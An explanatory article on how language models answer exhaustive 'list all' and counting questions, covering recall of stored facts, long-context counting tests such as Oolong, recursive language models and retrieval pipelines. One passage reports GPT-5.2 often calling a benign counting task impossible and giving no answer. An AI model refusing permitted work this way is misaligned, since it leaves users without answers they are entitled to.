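Grading can also make models' recall look worse than it is. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) used questions such as which teams Lionel Messi has played for, and counted an answer only if it matched the database's wording. For the material of the Washington Square Arch, "marble" was marked wrong because the database has "Tuckahoe marble". When the researchers restricted Llama 3.1 70B's answers to a list of valid names, its F1 rose from 32% to 46%. Some of that gain probably came from the list ruling out impossible answers. ListQA mostly avoids the wording problem by using a language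 model as the grader, which agreed with human graders on 93% of items.

### Never learned, or stored and not reached?

A model may omit an item from a list because it never learned the item or because the question doesn't prompt it to recall it. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran attribute omissions to missing knowledge. When they put the source Wikipedia page into the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6% to 84.7%, and the nine models they tested this way gained between 34 and 65 points. This shows that the models can usually assemble a list from a page they are given. But providing the page would help just as much if a model had stored a fact and couldn't recall it, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

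Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. The model does each task eight times without reasoning, and more than half of its gradable answers on at least one of the tasks must be right.

To count as knowing the fact, the model must also answer four questions correctly without the passage. For the fact that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, two differently worded questions ask where Oasis first played, and two ask which band played its first show at the Boardwalk. In the paper's title, "lost keys" are facts that a model has stored but cannot give in answer to these questions, and "empty shelves" are facts it has not stored.

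GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all of the 2,150 facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them, and reasoning cut that share to 11–12%. With reasoning, models built for it recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those that they had not stored. Reasoning adds no outside information, so this difference suggests that it mostly helps models find what they have already stored. GPT-5.6 Sol may likewise have already stored the second accounts that it produced on ElephantBench only after reasoning.

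A page's popularity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 85% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63% from the obscure ones. Reasoning cut that 21-point gap to 12.5 points.

The direction of the question also affected recall. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text (for example, asking where Oasis played) and 74% when the question reversed that order. Reasoning reduced the difference to two percentage points. The reversed questions were no harder than the others in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise answers they failed to produce.

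This probably matters for lists. A film's page may say that it won an award, while someone who wants a list starts from the award and asks for the films. Unless the model also learned from a page that lists the winners, it has to answer a reversed question for every film. The multiple-choice result suggests that a model could confirm some of the films it left out if someone named them, but that person would need a list of candidates.

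In this test, a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks when given about 100 words of helpful context, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four questions without that context. Some of the gap between storage and recall therefore comes from the definitions. The facts also come from Wikipedia and have one answer each, so the near-complete storage may not extend to the obscure award nominations in ListQA. To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to run the sentence-completion test on each item that a model leaves out of a list.

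In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while failures to recall stored facts became more common. A small model that gives a short list may not have stored the rest. If a leading model gives a short list, it is worth asking again with reasoning turned on, because the model may have stored items it failed to recall.

### When the number and the list disagree

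When asked about a person's children, a model may give a number that doesn't match the names it lists. One likely reason is that texts often give a total without naming the members. *Answering Count Questions with Structured Answers from Text* (2022) examined questions people asked a search engine. When a text snippet supplied the count, the individual items came up in only 20% of cases, compared with 90% when a structured database could answer. A model trained on such text can learn that someone had six children without learning their names.

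In GPTKB v1.5, a collection of facts extracted from GPT-4.1, some entries under "children" hold names and others hold only numbers. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* treats this as an inconsistency in the model itself.

The order of the answer also matters. A model writes one token at a time, so if it gives the number first, it can't have counted the list, which it hasn't written yet. Even when it writes the list first, it still has to count the items correctly. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tests counting separately by showing models lists of 3 to 15 items and asking only for the number.

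*Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting* (2026) requires models to give both a list and a count, but about long videos rather than remembered facts. GPT-5 ranked first of 22 models at listing the relevant instances, with an F1 of 30%, but third at counting. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked sixth at listing and first at counting, with 24% of its counts correct. The paper attributes poor counts from models that list well to a failure to add up the evidence. It attributes good counts from models that list poorly to guessing. The rankings do not show how often a model's count contradicts its own list.

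If a model gives a count of six but lists only four items, the list is probably incomplete, or the count is wrong. A match between the two is weaker evidence that the list is correct. One ListQA question asks which films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film, which had four winners in the years covered. A model returned four titles, but it included *Wonderlus*, which had only been nominated, and omitted *Kanarie*, which had won.

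### Gaps in the answer keys

All these scores depend on the answer keys, which may be incomplete. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked a sample of 481 answers against the source tables and found errors in 1.7%, but they did not look for items that the tables lacked. A model loses points if it names a real winner who is missing from the table. ElephantBench has verified sources for each value in its answer sets, but this does not rule out a third value. A response that counts as complete may therefore still omit correct items.

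Scores from memory also don't predict how well a model will do once it has sources. On ListQA, GPT-5.4 mini outscored Gemma 4 31B from memory, 27% to 16%, but Gemma did better when the prompt included the Wikipedia page, 80.5% to 75.8%. Even the second comparison didn't test searching, because the researchers had already found the right page.

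## Tests with all the text in the prompt

When a search system leaves an item out, the document that mentions it may never have reached the model. Researchers can rule this out by putting all the text into the prompt. If an item is still missing from the answer, the model overlooked it, misjudged it or left it out when adding up the items.

### How Oolong tests counting

Much of this research uses Oolong, a test from *OOLONG* (2025) by Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues. The synthetic half starts from ten datasets of labeled short texts, such as text messages marked as spam or not and news headlines sorted by topic. The researchers fill a prompt with these texts, up to a target length between 1,000 and 4 million tokens, and give each text a date and a user number. They leave out the labels, so the model has to classify the texts itself. For some questions, the model has to count the texts with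 a certain label or find the most common label. Other questions are about particular users, or about changes after a certain date.

Each text is easy to classify on its own. Bertsch and colleagues discarded any text that both GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick got wrong, which removed less than 0.7% of each dataset.

The other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show whose cast plays the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. Fans had recorded the dice rolls and spells by hand, so there are checked answers to questions such as how many rolls an episode contains. A prompt holds between one and 24 episodes, or 55,000 to 1.3 million tokens. The transcripts don't divide neatly into records. Players may discuss one spell for many turns or revise an event after the fact, so the model has to work out what counts as one event. When the researchers gave models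 the episode number without the transcript, the best run got 6 of 100 questions right, so memorised statistics are unlikely to help much.

Answers such as a label or a date have to match exactly. For a number, the score depends on the distance between the true count y and the model's count ŷ:

score = 0.75^|y − ŷ|

A count that is off by one earns 0.75, and one that is off by ten earns 0.06.

### Scores fall as the text gets longer

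The table shows scores on the synthetic half, in percent, by prompt length in tokens.

| Model | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 54.0 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 23.1 |

All of these prompts fit comfortably in the models' context windows. Scores declined similarly on the transcripts, where GPT-5 fell from 58.7% on one episode to 36.5% on three.

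The scoring rule exaggerates the decline somewhat. At about 90 tokens per headline, a prompt of 8,000 tokens holds roughly 86 headlines and one of 128,000 tokens holds roughly 1,380. With four topics, the average count per topic rises from about 22 to about 346. A model whose counts are always 5% off would miss by about 1 in the short prompt and score 0.75, but by about 17 in the long prompt and score less than 0.01. That difference matters to anyone who needs the exact number, but it doesn't mean that the model processes each headline less accurately.

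Models from 2026 still do worse on longer texts. In *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026), GPT-5.4's score on synthetic Oolong questions fell from 72% at 10,000 tokens to 48% at 320,000, where guessing would have earned 16%. These scores are rough because there were only 30 questions per length. The same model stayed near 95% at every length on RULER, an older test that mostly involves finding planted facts. In *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol read the text directly and scored 64% on 50 questions at 128,000 tokens. That is about level with Gemini 3 Pro in the table, but with so few questions the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

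### Where the errors come from

Bertsch and colleagues tested whether misclassified texts cause the errors by printing the correct label beside every text. The model then only had to pick out the relevant texts and add them up, which a short program could do perfectly. Four models' scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain wasn't consistently larger in longer prompts. Most of the errors therefore come from selecting the texts and adding them up.

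A model that reasons in writing can keep a running tally, which avoids the difficulty of computing totals through attention. But labelling 1,380 headlines one at a time takes a lot of output, and models often reach their output limit before they finish. On 64% of the questions with 256,000-token prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its limit before giving an answer. Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45%. Raising GPT-5 nano's reasoning setting improved its scores only on prompts of up to about 64,000 tokens.

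GPT-5.2 often responded that the task was impossible and gave no answer. At 256,000 tokens it attempted 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% of those right. GPT-5.2 scored much lower overall, even though it was more accurate when it answered. Oolong gives a refusal zero and a near miss partial credit, although someone who needs a dependable count would prefer a refusal to a wrong number.

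GPT-5 scored 16 points lower on one episode and 18 points lower on two when it used keyword search on the transcripts, in up to five steps, instead of reading them.

Most questions in Oolong are about counts and comparisons. Pham and colleagues instead required complete lists and gave no partial credit. In one of their tasks, about 120,000 tokens of documents describe 160 people, and the model has to name all five who meet every condition. The evidence is scattered and indirect. For example, a fondness for watermelon shows that someone enjoys fruit, but owning a watermelon-scented candle does not. GPT-5.6 Sol named exactly the right five in 58% of cases. If it added no wrong names and its misses were independent, that would mean it found each person about 90% of the time. Three of the other four models, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi-K2.6, never produced a correct set when reading the documents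 directly.

Length is only part of what makes these tasks hard. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several basic tasks in prompts of about 128,000 tokens, but all scores dropped sharply as the researchers made the tasks harder.

### Judging documents one by one and comparing them

One reason some questions are harder than others is that the work they require grows faster with the collection. Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, turn this into a measure called corpus task complexity. They imagine an oracle, a perfect judge that can answer questions about a few documents at a time, and count how often a solver would have to consult it. A task has complexity g(N) if the most economical method that always works satisfies

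f(C, q) ≤ α · g(N)

for every collection C and question q in the task. Here f is the number of consultations, N is the number of documents and α is a constant. It is often hard to prove which method is the most economical, so Singhal and colleagues classify each task by the best method they can find.

Suppose a company has 1,000 customer records. Finding all the complaints takes 1,000 judgements, one for each record. Finding all the records that contradict each other can take 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500, because any record might contradict any other. Doubling the number of records to 2,000 doubles the first figure and roughly quadruples the second, to 1,999,000.

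Errors multiply in the same way. If a judge wrongly answers "yes" one time in 1,000, the list of complaints will contain about one false entry and the list of contradictions about 500. To limit the false contradictions to one, the judge would have to be about 500 times as reliable.

Oolong is in the easier class despite its low scores, because a solver can classify each text separately and then add up the labels. Singhal and colleagues surveyed 12 established tasks, including Oolong and several kinds of document retrieval, and found that the work grows in proportion to N in all of them. They added 10 tasks in which the work grows faster. One is to find all the claims that contradict each other in a set of sentences from medical abstracts. Another is to find the passages on the rarest topic when the number of topics grows with the collection, so a solver must compare each passage with an example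 of every topic. The 22 tasks form CTC-Bench.

A model might do badly on such tasks just because they are unfamiliar. To make this less likely, Singhal and colleagues trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, for each task. They trained nearly every copy on 20,000 examples, spread evenly over five lengths from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, and tested the copies at the same lengths. From the shortest length to the longest, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79 on the 12 easier tasks and from 0.85 to 0.51 on the 10 harder ones.

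A second experiment supports the explanation that the harder tasks are hard because they require comparing documents. In ordinary attention, every token can draw on every earlier token, including tokens in other documents. Singhal and colleagues also trained models with block-sparse attention, which takes less computation. In these models, tokens in a document can draw only on that document, while tokens in the question and answer can draw on all of them. This restriction made almost no difference on the easier tasks but reduced the average score on the harder ones by 27% at 2,000 tokens and by 66% at 32,000.

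Training on short texts didn't prepare the models for long ones either. Singhal and colleagues tested the models on 10 of the tasks at 128,000 tokens, four times the longest training length. The models kept 28% to 100% of their 32,000-token score on the easier tasks but only 4% to 14% on the harder ones.

These results come mainly from one small model, and many of the tasks are artificial. The number of comparisons is also a worst case. For example, one of the harder tasks asks which documents lack an identical copy in a second collection, and a program could answer it by sorting the documents instead of comparing every pair. Shortcuts are difficult when the comparison depends on meaning, because no sorting rule brings together two claims that contradict each other in different words.

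Ordinary "list all" questions can involve this kind of comparison task, because merging duplicates may require comparing every name with every other. A system could therefore be good at spotting mentions and still report the wrong number of items.

### How a recursive language model splits the work

Since models read short texts more reliably than long ones, an obvious remedy is to cut the text into pieces and combine the results. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model decide how to do this. A recursive language model takes a prompt and returns an answer like any other model, but it works differently inside:

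1. The system stores the whole prompt as a variable in a Python programming environment. The model receives only a short description with the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing the rest.
2. The model writes code, perhaps to print a few lines and see how the records look. The system runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of the output.
3. The model writes a loop that cuts the text into pieces and sends each piece to a fresh model call, with an instruction such as to classify every question in it. The replies go into variables and don't fill up the main model's context window.
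4. The model writes more code to combine the replies, for instance by adding up the labels. It can inspect the result and try again.
5. When the code stores a value in a variable named "Final", the system returns that value as the answer.

Having the model write code to process the text suits exhaustive questions because a loop can cover every piece of the text and a program adds without mistakes. The code can also assemble a longer answer than the model could write in one go. But the model may filter the text by keyword instead of looping through all of it, and then it will miss records that use other words.

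The calls can go several levels deep. At a recursion depth of 0, the model can write code but not call other models. At a depth of 1, it can call ordinary models. At greater depths, the models it calls are themselves recursive language models.

### Gains and costs

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested the method on 50 Oolong questions with prompts of 131,000 tokens. They also wrote OOLONG-Pairs, which has 20 questions about the same kind of data. Each answer is a list that depends on nearly all pairs of entries. OOLONG-Pairs has prompts of 32,000 tokens and is scored by F1. In the table, GPT-5 is the main model, the cheaper GPT-5 mini handles the pieces, and the costs are averages per question.

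| Method | Oolong | Cost | OOLONG-Pairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads everything | 44.0 | $0.14 | 0.1 | $0.16 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 36.0 | $0.37 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 56.0 | $0.43 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| Recursive, depth 2 | 56.5 | $1.10 | 65.5 | $0.33 |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 | $0.51 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

On Oolong, code without model calls did worse than plain reading because it had to rely on keywords. Adding model calls raised the score by 20 points. On OOLONG-Pairs, code alone accounts for more than half of the improvement. GPT-5 probably scored near zero there partly because the lists can be too long for a model to write out directly, as well as because of trouble with comparisons.

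The typical run cost less than having GPT-5 read everything, but a few runs went on for a long time without finding an answer and raised the average cost. Greater depth needs a model that writes reliable code. With Qwen3-Coder, which made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, the Oolong score fell from 48% at depth 1 to 26% at depth 2.

Later comparisons are less favourable to recursion. Recursive language models still scored higher than models given the full text in the prompt, but lower than coding agents, which keep the text in files and work on it with ordinary programming tools. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists results for GPT-5 on 199 Oolong questions with texts of up to 4 million tokens: 59% with the full text in the prompt, 64% for a recursive language model and 72% for a coding agent. Pham and colleagues got a similar ranking with GPT-5.6 Sol at 128,000 tokens. The model scored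 64% at $0.69 a question with the full text in the prompt, 78% at $3.70 as a recursive model, and 86% at $0.22 with a coding agent called mini-swe-agent.

No method of splitting the work was best on Pham and colleagues' stricter tasks. In one task, the model must find the 15 memos, out of 700, that contradict facts established by other memos. GPT-5.6 Sol found exactly the right 15 in 44% of cases by reading, in 92% as a recursive model at $7.23 per case, and in 100% with the coding agent mini-swe-agent at $0.58 per case. The agent collected the memos' statements into one table and checked them all with a script.

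However, both methods did worse than direct reading at naming five people out of 160. The recursive model scored 44% and the coding agent 42%, while direct reading scored 58%. When the task was to find every pair of equivalent programs among 200, the recursive model got only 2% of the sets right at $7.86 each, while direct reading got 44% right at $0.78 each. The recursive model used its calls to sort the programs into broad families by purpose, but each family contained many near-copies that behaved slightly differently. That left too many candidates to compare, so splitting up the text barely reduced the hard part of the task.

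Splitting the work can also lose items when the results are combined. Sandlund trained a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to halve a document repeatedly and hand the pieces to copies of itself, each of which could hold at most 8,000 tokens. On Oolong, it scored 47% on documents of 320,000 tokens, close to GPT-5.4's 48%, although its errors in classifying and merging built up with length. On a RULER task about the most common words in a text, its score fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000, because it discarded information as it merged. This can happen, for example, if each copy passes on only the top words from its own piece, so that a word fairly common in every piece but at the top of none is lost.

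Models without such training often split the work badly. When Sandlund gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same tools, it created so many copies of itself that 100 questions cost more than $300, and it still overcounted.

### Training on short texts and testing on long ones

Training a model on very long texts is expensive, so it would help if a model could learn from short texts how to split up the work on long ones. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested this with another small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained it on Oolong questions with 32,000 tokens and tested it at 256,000. For OOLONG-Pairs, they trained it at 8,000 tokens and tested it at 32,000. When the model read everything directly, training raised its scores much more on short texts than on long ones. When it worked as a recursive language model, its scores on long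 texts rose roughly in step with those on short texts.

Their proposed explanation is that a longer text only makes the loop run more times. The main model writes nearly the same program as before, and each call still receives a short piece of a familiar kind. They found that the calls classified Oolong texts about as accurately in the long tests as in training. Oolong training didn't carry over in the same way for Pi, a coding agent that could also hand work to copies of itself. Pi had learned habits that work only on short texts, such as reading fixed portions of the data or writing out long intermediate lists by hand.

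The skill did not transfer to every new task. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab also trained a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, on a mixture of short tasks. Its score rose from 33% to 47% on long *Critical Role* transcripts but stayed at about 19% on selected CTC-Bench tasks of up to a million tokens.

They then had Claude Opus 5.5 study separate examples from each benchmark and design artificial exercises that could be solved in the same way. RLM-27B, a version of the model trained on worked solutions to these exercises, scored 40% on the CTC-Bench tasks and 43% on the transcripts. It also handed pieces to other calls in 97% of its runs, up from 43% before training. Because the exercises were tailored to the benchmarks, the gains are weak evidence of how the model would handle a kind of question it wasn't prepared for.

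## Retrieval-augmented systems on fixed document collections

When a collection is too long for one prompt, a search step selects the passages the model reads. This step can leave out an item before the model has a chance to count it. With a fixed collection, researchers can label the passages that hold parts of the answer and check which ones the system retrieved.

### One question through the pipeline

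Zhu and colleagues built a test of this kind, AGGBench, based on 45 research papers about retrieval systems. One of its questions is "How many papers apply to the legal domain?"

A standard RAG system miscounted papers because one chunk with necessary evidence was worded so differently from the question that it ranked below the top k. The language model never received that chunk, and nothing in the prompt could show that a paper was missing.

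Searching repeatedly didn't fix this. RAT, which alternates between reasoning and retrieval, stopped after finding only part of the evidence. HippoRAG, which turns the documents into a graph of entities and relations in advance, failed because its graph had no category for the legal domain.

Zhu and colleagues' own method, DFA, answered the question correctly. It works in three steps:

1. Disambiguation. The model looks for unclear terms and asks the user about them. In "How many experiments mention dataset X?", for instance, an experiment could be a whole paper or one section of it.
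2. Filtering. The model chooses a search tool and its settings, such as a keyword search for "legal" and "law", and keeps every chunk that matches. It looks at what the filter discarded as well as what it kept, and can undo a filter that removed too much.
3. Aggregation. The model reads the remaining chunks in batches, decides which items qualify and merges duplicates.

There is no fixed limit (k) on the number of chunks, so a long answer set isn't automatically cut off. Seeing the discarded chunks also helps the model keep evidence. When the researchers showed it only the chunks it had kept, the share of evidence that survived filtering fell from 63% to 55%.

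### Nearly right counts without the items

AGGBench has 362 questions, of which 262 combine two or three conditions with "and" or "or". A language model judged every question-chunk pair, and people then checked the plausible matches and corrected about 10% of the labels. For the full version of the test, Zhu and colleagues added unrelated documents and dropped some questions. The collection grew from 4,755 chunks to 16,294, and the share of chunks with evidence fell from 6.2% to 1.1%.

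The table gives the share of evidence chunks that each method kept and its average count error.

| Method | Evidence kept, 45 papers | Count error | Evidence kept, full collection | Count error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without documents | 0% | 3.91 | 0% | 3.74 |
| Standard RAG | 4.2% | 3.52 | 0.8% | 2.33 |
| HippoRAG | 4.1% | 3.51 | 9.2% | 2.35 |
| smolagents (a coding agent) | 5.0% | 6.82 | 2.6% | 2.67 |
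| DFA | 62.3% | 2.67 | 21.1% | 3.17 |

A nearly correct count is very weak evidence that a system found the items. On the full collection, standard RAG had the smallest count error even though it kept less than 1% of the evidence, while DFA kept about 26 times as much and had a larger error. Standard RAG kept too little to have found the items, so its counts were probably close because many of the true counts are small. Of the 362 questions, 197 have five or fewer answers, so a system that always answered "three" would be off by at most three on more than half of them.

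On the 45 papers, raising the number of chunks retrieved (k) from 5 to 50 increased standard RAG's recall of the evidence only from 4% to 7%. The largest answer set has 29 items, so 50 chunks would often have had room for all the evidence, and most of the loss must come from the ranking. (Recall was 9% at k = 20. A longer list from the same ranking can't contain less evidence, so something else must have varied between runs.) Between k = 5 and k = 50, the average error rose from 0.46 to 1.86 times the true count. An undercount can't be off by more than the true count, so an average above 1 means that the system often counted things that didn't qualify.

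This comparison used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for every method. Zhu and colleagues tried newer models only with DFA. With Gemini 3 Flash, DFA kept 49% of the evidence on the full collection, up from 21%, and its count error fell slightly to 2.87. With Qwen3 32B, it kept 48%, but its count error was 5.07. DFA still lost about half of the evidence with both models, and keeping more evidence did not guarantee a more accurate count.

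The wording of the documents matters too. In SpiderQA, a companion test, a program wrote the documents by filling templates with database rows. Most existing methods kept more than 80% of the evidence on this very regular text, but their counts were still off by more than six on average.

### Questions about a whole collection of résumés

Counting is one of several tasks that need complete data. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built a test called GlobalQA from more than 2,000 real résumés, with over 13,000 questions of four types:

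- Counting: how many candidates meet some conditions.
- Extremes: which candidate has the most or least of something.
- Sorting: putting the qualifying candidates in order.
- Top-k extraction: sorting them and returning only the first few.

About 43% of the questions depend on more than 20 documents, but the systems fetched only 20 at a time, so a single search couldn't collect all the documents needed to answer those questions.

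The best existing method averaged an F1 of 1.51 out of 100 on GlobalQA with Qwen2.5-14B. IRCoT, which searches again after each reasoning step, scored 41.1 with a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, where a question needs only a few documents. With the same model, it scored 1.02 on GlobalQA.

Luo and colleagues also built a system, GlobalRAG. It retrieves whole documents, uses a small model to discard irrelevant ones, and passes the rest to programs that count, compare or sort. It averaged 6.63 with the 14-billion-parameter model and did best on sorting, at 14.65. It scored 0.01 on counting, although it had a program for that task. Its document sets for the counting questions had an F1 of 13 against the correct sets, so the program was counting the wrong résumés.

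Replacing whole résumés with 512-token chunks lowered GlobalRAG's F1 in that experiment from 7.27 to 0.40. A chunk may give a person's years of experience but not their profession, when the question depends on both.

The scores exaggerate how badly the systems did, because GlobalQA measures F1 over the words of the answer. A correct number inside a long sentence scores low, and a count that is off by one gets no credit for the number. The answer keys may also contain errors. A program composed the questions, a language model searched the collection for documents that the retriever had missed, and Luo and colleagues considered it impractical to check such answers by hand. The test shows that these pipelines break down on questions about a whole collection, but all the models that answered were small, so the figure of 1.51 is little evidence of what a leading model could do.

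### Documents that models recognise but searches don't find

Some documents are hard to find because they never state the property being searched for. An analyst might want every tweet that mocks people for treating a distant war as entertainment, including those that do it only through irony. *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) calls such questions oblique and builds five tests from them. For three of the tests, a language model read each document once and described the hidden property, such as the stance a tweet implies. Models then grouped documents with the same property and wrote a question for each group, avoiding the documents' own words.

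The researchers compared searching with judging to find out whether relevant documents are hard to recognise or only hard to find. For the judging test, they gathered about 300 candidates per question from embedding searches and added any relevant documents that were missing. GPT-5.2 then ranked the candidates by reading them in small batches. The table shows the share of relevant documents in each system's top 100. The search agent is also GPT-5.2 and gets four searches of 25 documents each.

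| Task | Documents | Gemini Embedding 2 | Search agent | GPT-5.2 judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with an implied stance | 72,122 | 23% | 22% | 74% |
| Chatbot conversations with a certain failure | 507,729 | 13% | 9% | 83% |
| Maths problems with the same proof technique | 3,508 | 40% | 42% | 81% |
| Texts by the same author | 10,389 | 36% | 4% | 80% |
| One half-remembered passage from Congress | 213,650 | 13% | 19% | 100% |

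Judging looks easier than it would be in practice, because picking 100 of 300 candidates at random would find about a third of the relevant ones. A model that judged half a million conversations would also encounter far more near-misses. Related OpenAI models helped create the labels for the tweets, conversations and maths problems, so GPT-5.2 might match those labels just because it is similar to the models that helped create them. That can't explain the equally wide gap in the last two rows, where the right answers come from known authorship and known passages.

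A capable model chose the search agent's queries, but this helped only when rewording a query could bring the search closer to its target. The agent did worse than plain embedding search at finding texts by the same author, probably because turning a text into search terms keeps its topic but loses its style.

The answer keys were also incomplete. After running the systems, Tchuindjo and colleagues used a model to judge the retrieved tweets that had no label, and the average number of relevant tweets per question rose from 11.7 to 16.6. The original labels had missed at least 29% of the relevant tweets. Measured against the expanded labels, Gemini Embedding 2 found 43% of the relevant tweets, up from 23% but still less than half.

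If models can recognise these documents, one could read the whole collection for each question. For the chatbot conversations, that would mean reading about two billion characters, or roughly 500 million tokens, every time. Better retrievers would need much less computation. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) describes one trained specifically for oblique questions, which beat both the search agent and Gemini Embedding 2 on the four tasks reported. But its scores for the top ten results were only 0.17 to 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards putting relevant documents first.

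### Turning the documents into a table

Another repair is to read everything once, before any questions arrive, and store the facts in a table. A database can then count all the matching rows exactly. Koshorek, Granot and colleagues (2025), in *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions*, automated this for collections in which every document describes one thing of the same kind, such as a hotel:

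1. A language model receives 12 sample documents and 10 sample questions and proposes a schema, which is a list of fields such as city and guest rating. Each field has a type, a description and example values. The model revises the schema over several rounds.
2. A model reads each document and fills in one row of the table. A program checks that each value has the right type.
3. The system computes statistics for each column, such as the lowest and highest rating or the set of values that occur.
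4. When a question arrives, a model uses the schema and the statistics to translate it into a database query. "How many hotels in Prague have a rating above 8?" might become `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM hotels WHERE city = 'Prague' AND rating > 8`.
5. The database runs the query on every row, and a model puts the result into words.

The search no longer has a cutoff, because the query covers every document that has a row.

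Koshorek and colleagues tested the system on 350 artificial hotel pages and on Wikipedia's pages about the 22 men's football World Cups up to 2022. They also tested it on FinanceBench, a test built on company filings, using only the questions that require calculation from the filings' figures. The table shows the percentage of answers that a GPT-4o grader accepted.

| System | Hotels | World Cup | FinanceBench |
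|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 33.1 | 67.6 | 59.8 |
| As much text as fits in the prompt | 47.3 | 44.1 | 4.0 |
| OpenAI's search service | 18.4 | 56.6 | 59.3 |
| Structured RAG, automatic schema | 51.8 | 76.9 | 23.4 |
| Structured RAG, hand-made schema | 89.9 | 85.6 | 72.5 |

Standard RAG fetched 40 chunks, so it saw at most 40 of the 350 hotels. Similar gaps led to wrong answers when the systems were asked for the average number of goals per World Cup tournament. Standard RAG found totals for 13 of the 22 tournaments and answered 133.8. The system given as much text as would fit in its context window had only eight tournaments, but its answer of 119.25 was closer to the correct figure, 123.64. Structured RAG used all 22 and answered correctly.

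The Hotels results are the most informative because o3, the OpenAI model behind the standard RAG system, answered only 5% of the Hotels questions without documents. It answered 71% of the World Cup questions that way, more than it did with retrieval. But the hotel pages suit the method unusually well, because the researchers generated them from a schema. The whole set is about 209,000 tokens, slightly too much for o3 but well within the million-token window of a 2026 model, so reading all of it directly would now be a fairer comparison.

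### What a table leaves out

The two bottom rows of the results differ only in the schema, and the hand-made one had every field the test questions needed. Koshorek and colleagues report that making it took only a few hours. But they knew the questions, and a company that builds a table for its contracts won't know everything its staff will ask next year. A question about a missing field has no answer in the table, as with HippoRAG and the legal domain.

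Richer descriptions help only a little. Tchuindjo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 describe each maths problem before seeing the questions, then searched the descriptions. This gave 23–35% of the improvement that came from searching descriptions of the property the questions were about. Koshorek and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which the table narrows the collection and ordinary RAG answers from the remaining documents. On the full FinanceBench, where most questions don't need calculation from many figures, the hybrid scored 70.2%, compared with 67.7% for standard RAG. For an exhaustive question, though, it is again limited to the top k results.

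Extraction errors are harder to notice, because a wrong value looks like any other. In the FinanceBench table, the automatic schema described one field as the company's capital expenditure without giving a unit. Two companies had the value 1, which meant one million for one and one billion for the other. Any query that compares or adds such values will run without an error and return a wrong result. Failures of this kind pushed the automatic schema far below standard RAG on FinanceBench.

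Duplicates are a problem whenever documents and items don't correspond one to one. In a table with a row for each document, two pages about the same hotel count as two hotels, and a page about ten hotels counts as one. The count also depends on which rule is chosen for merging duplicates. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a count of chemical compounds could be 7,900 if the system merges names by a standard chemical identifier and 10,200 if it merges only identical spellings. DFA puts similar chunks in the same batch so that it has fewer possible duplicates to compare across batches. The experiments measured how much work this saved but didn't report how often the merging was right.

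The model also has to read the whole collection before the first question, and again if someone needs a new field. For FinanceBench's 360 documents, which average about 110,000 tokens, that means reading 39 million tokens each time. This may be worthwhile for a stable collection that people query every day, but hardly for one question about a folder that changes weekly.

### Building the sets when the question arrives

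*Scalable RAG* (Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the upfront work by building only what a question needs. Its agent starts with the full set of documents and uses a text pattern to split it into matching and non-matching sets, which the system saves under names. The agent can combine saved sets, extract a number or date from each document, and have a program count or average the results. After each filter, the agent also receives a count of the excluded documents that contain an important word from the question.

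On the 350 hotel pages, using GPT-4.1, the new agent scored 56.0 with no preparation and 62.4 with a light index. Structured RAG with its automatic schema scored 46.6, and A-RAG, an agent that searches without saving sets, scored 22.0. On a smaller set of 50 hotels, removing the saved sets lowered the new agent's score from 71.7 to 38.4. All of these scores are well below the 89.9% that Structured RAG reached with a good schema, but that figure comes from a different grader.

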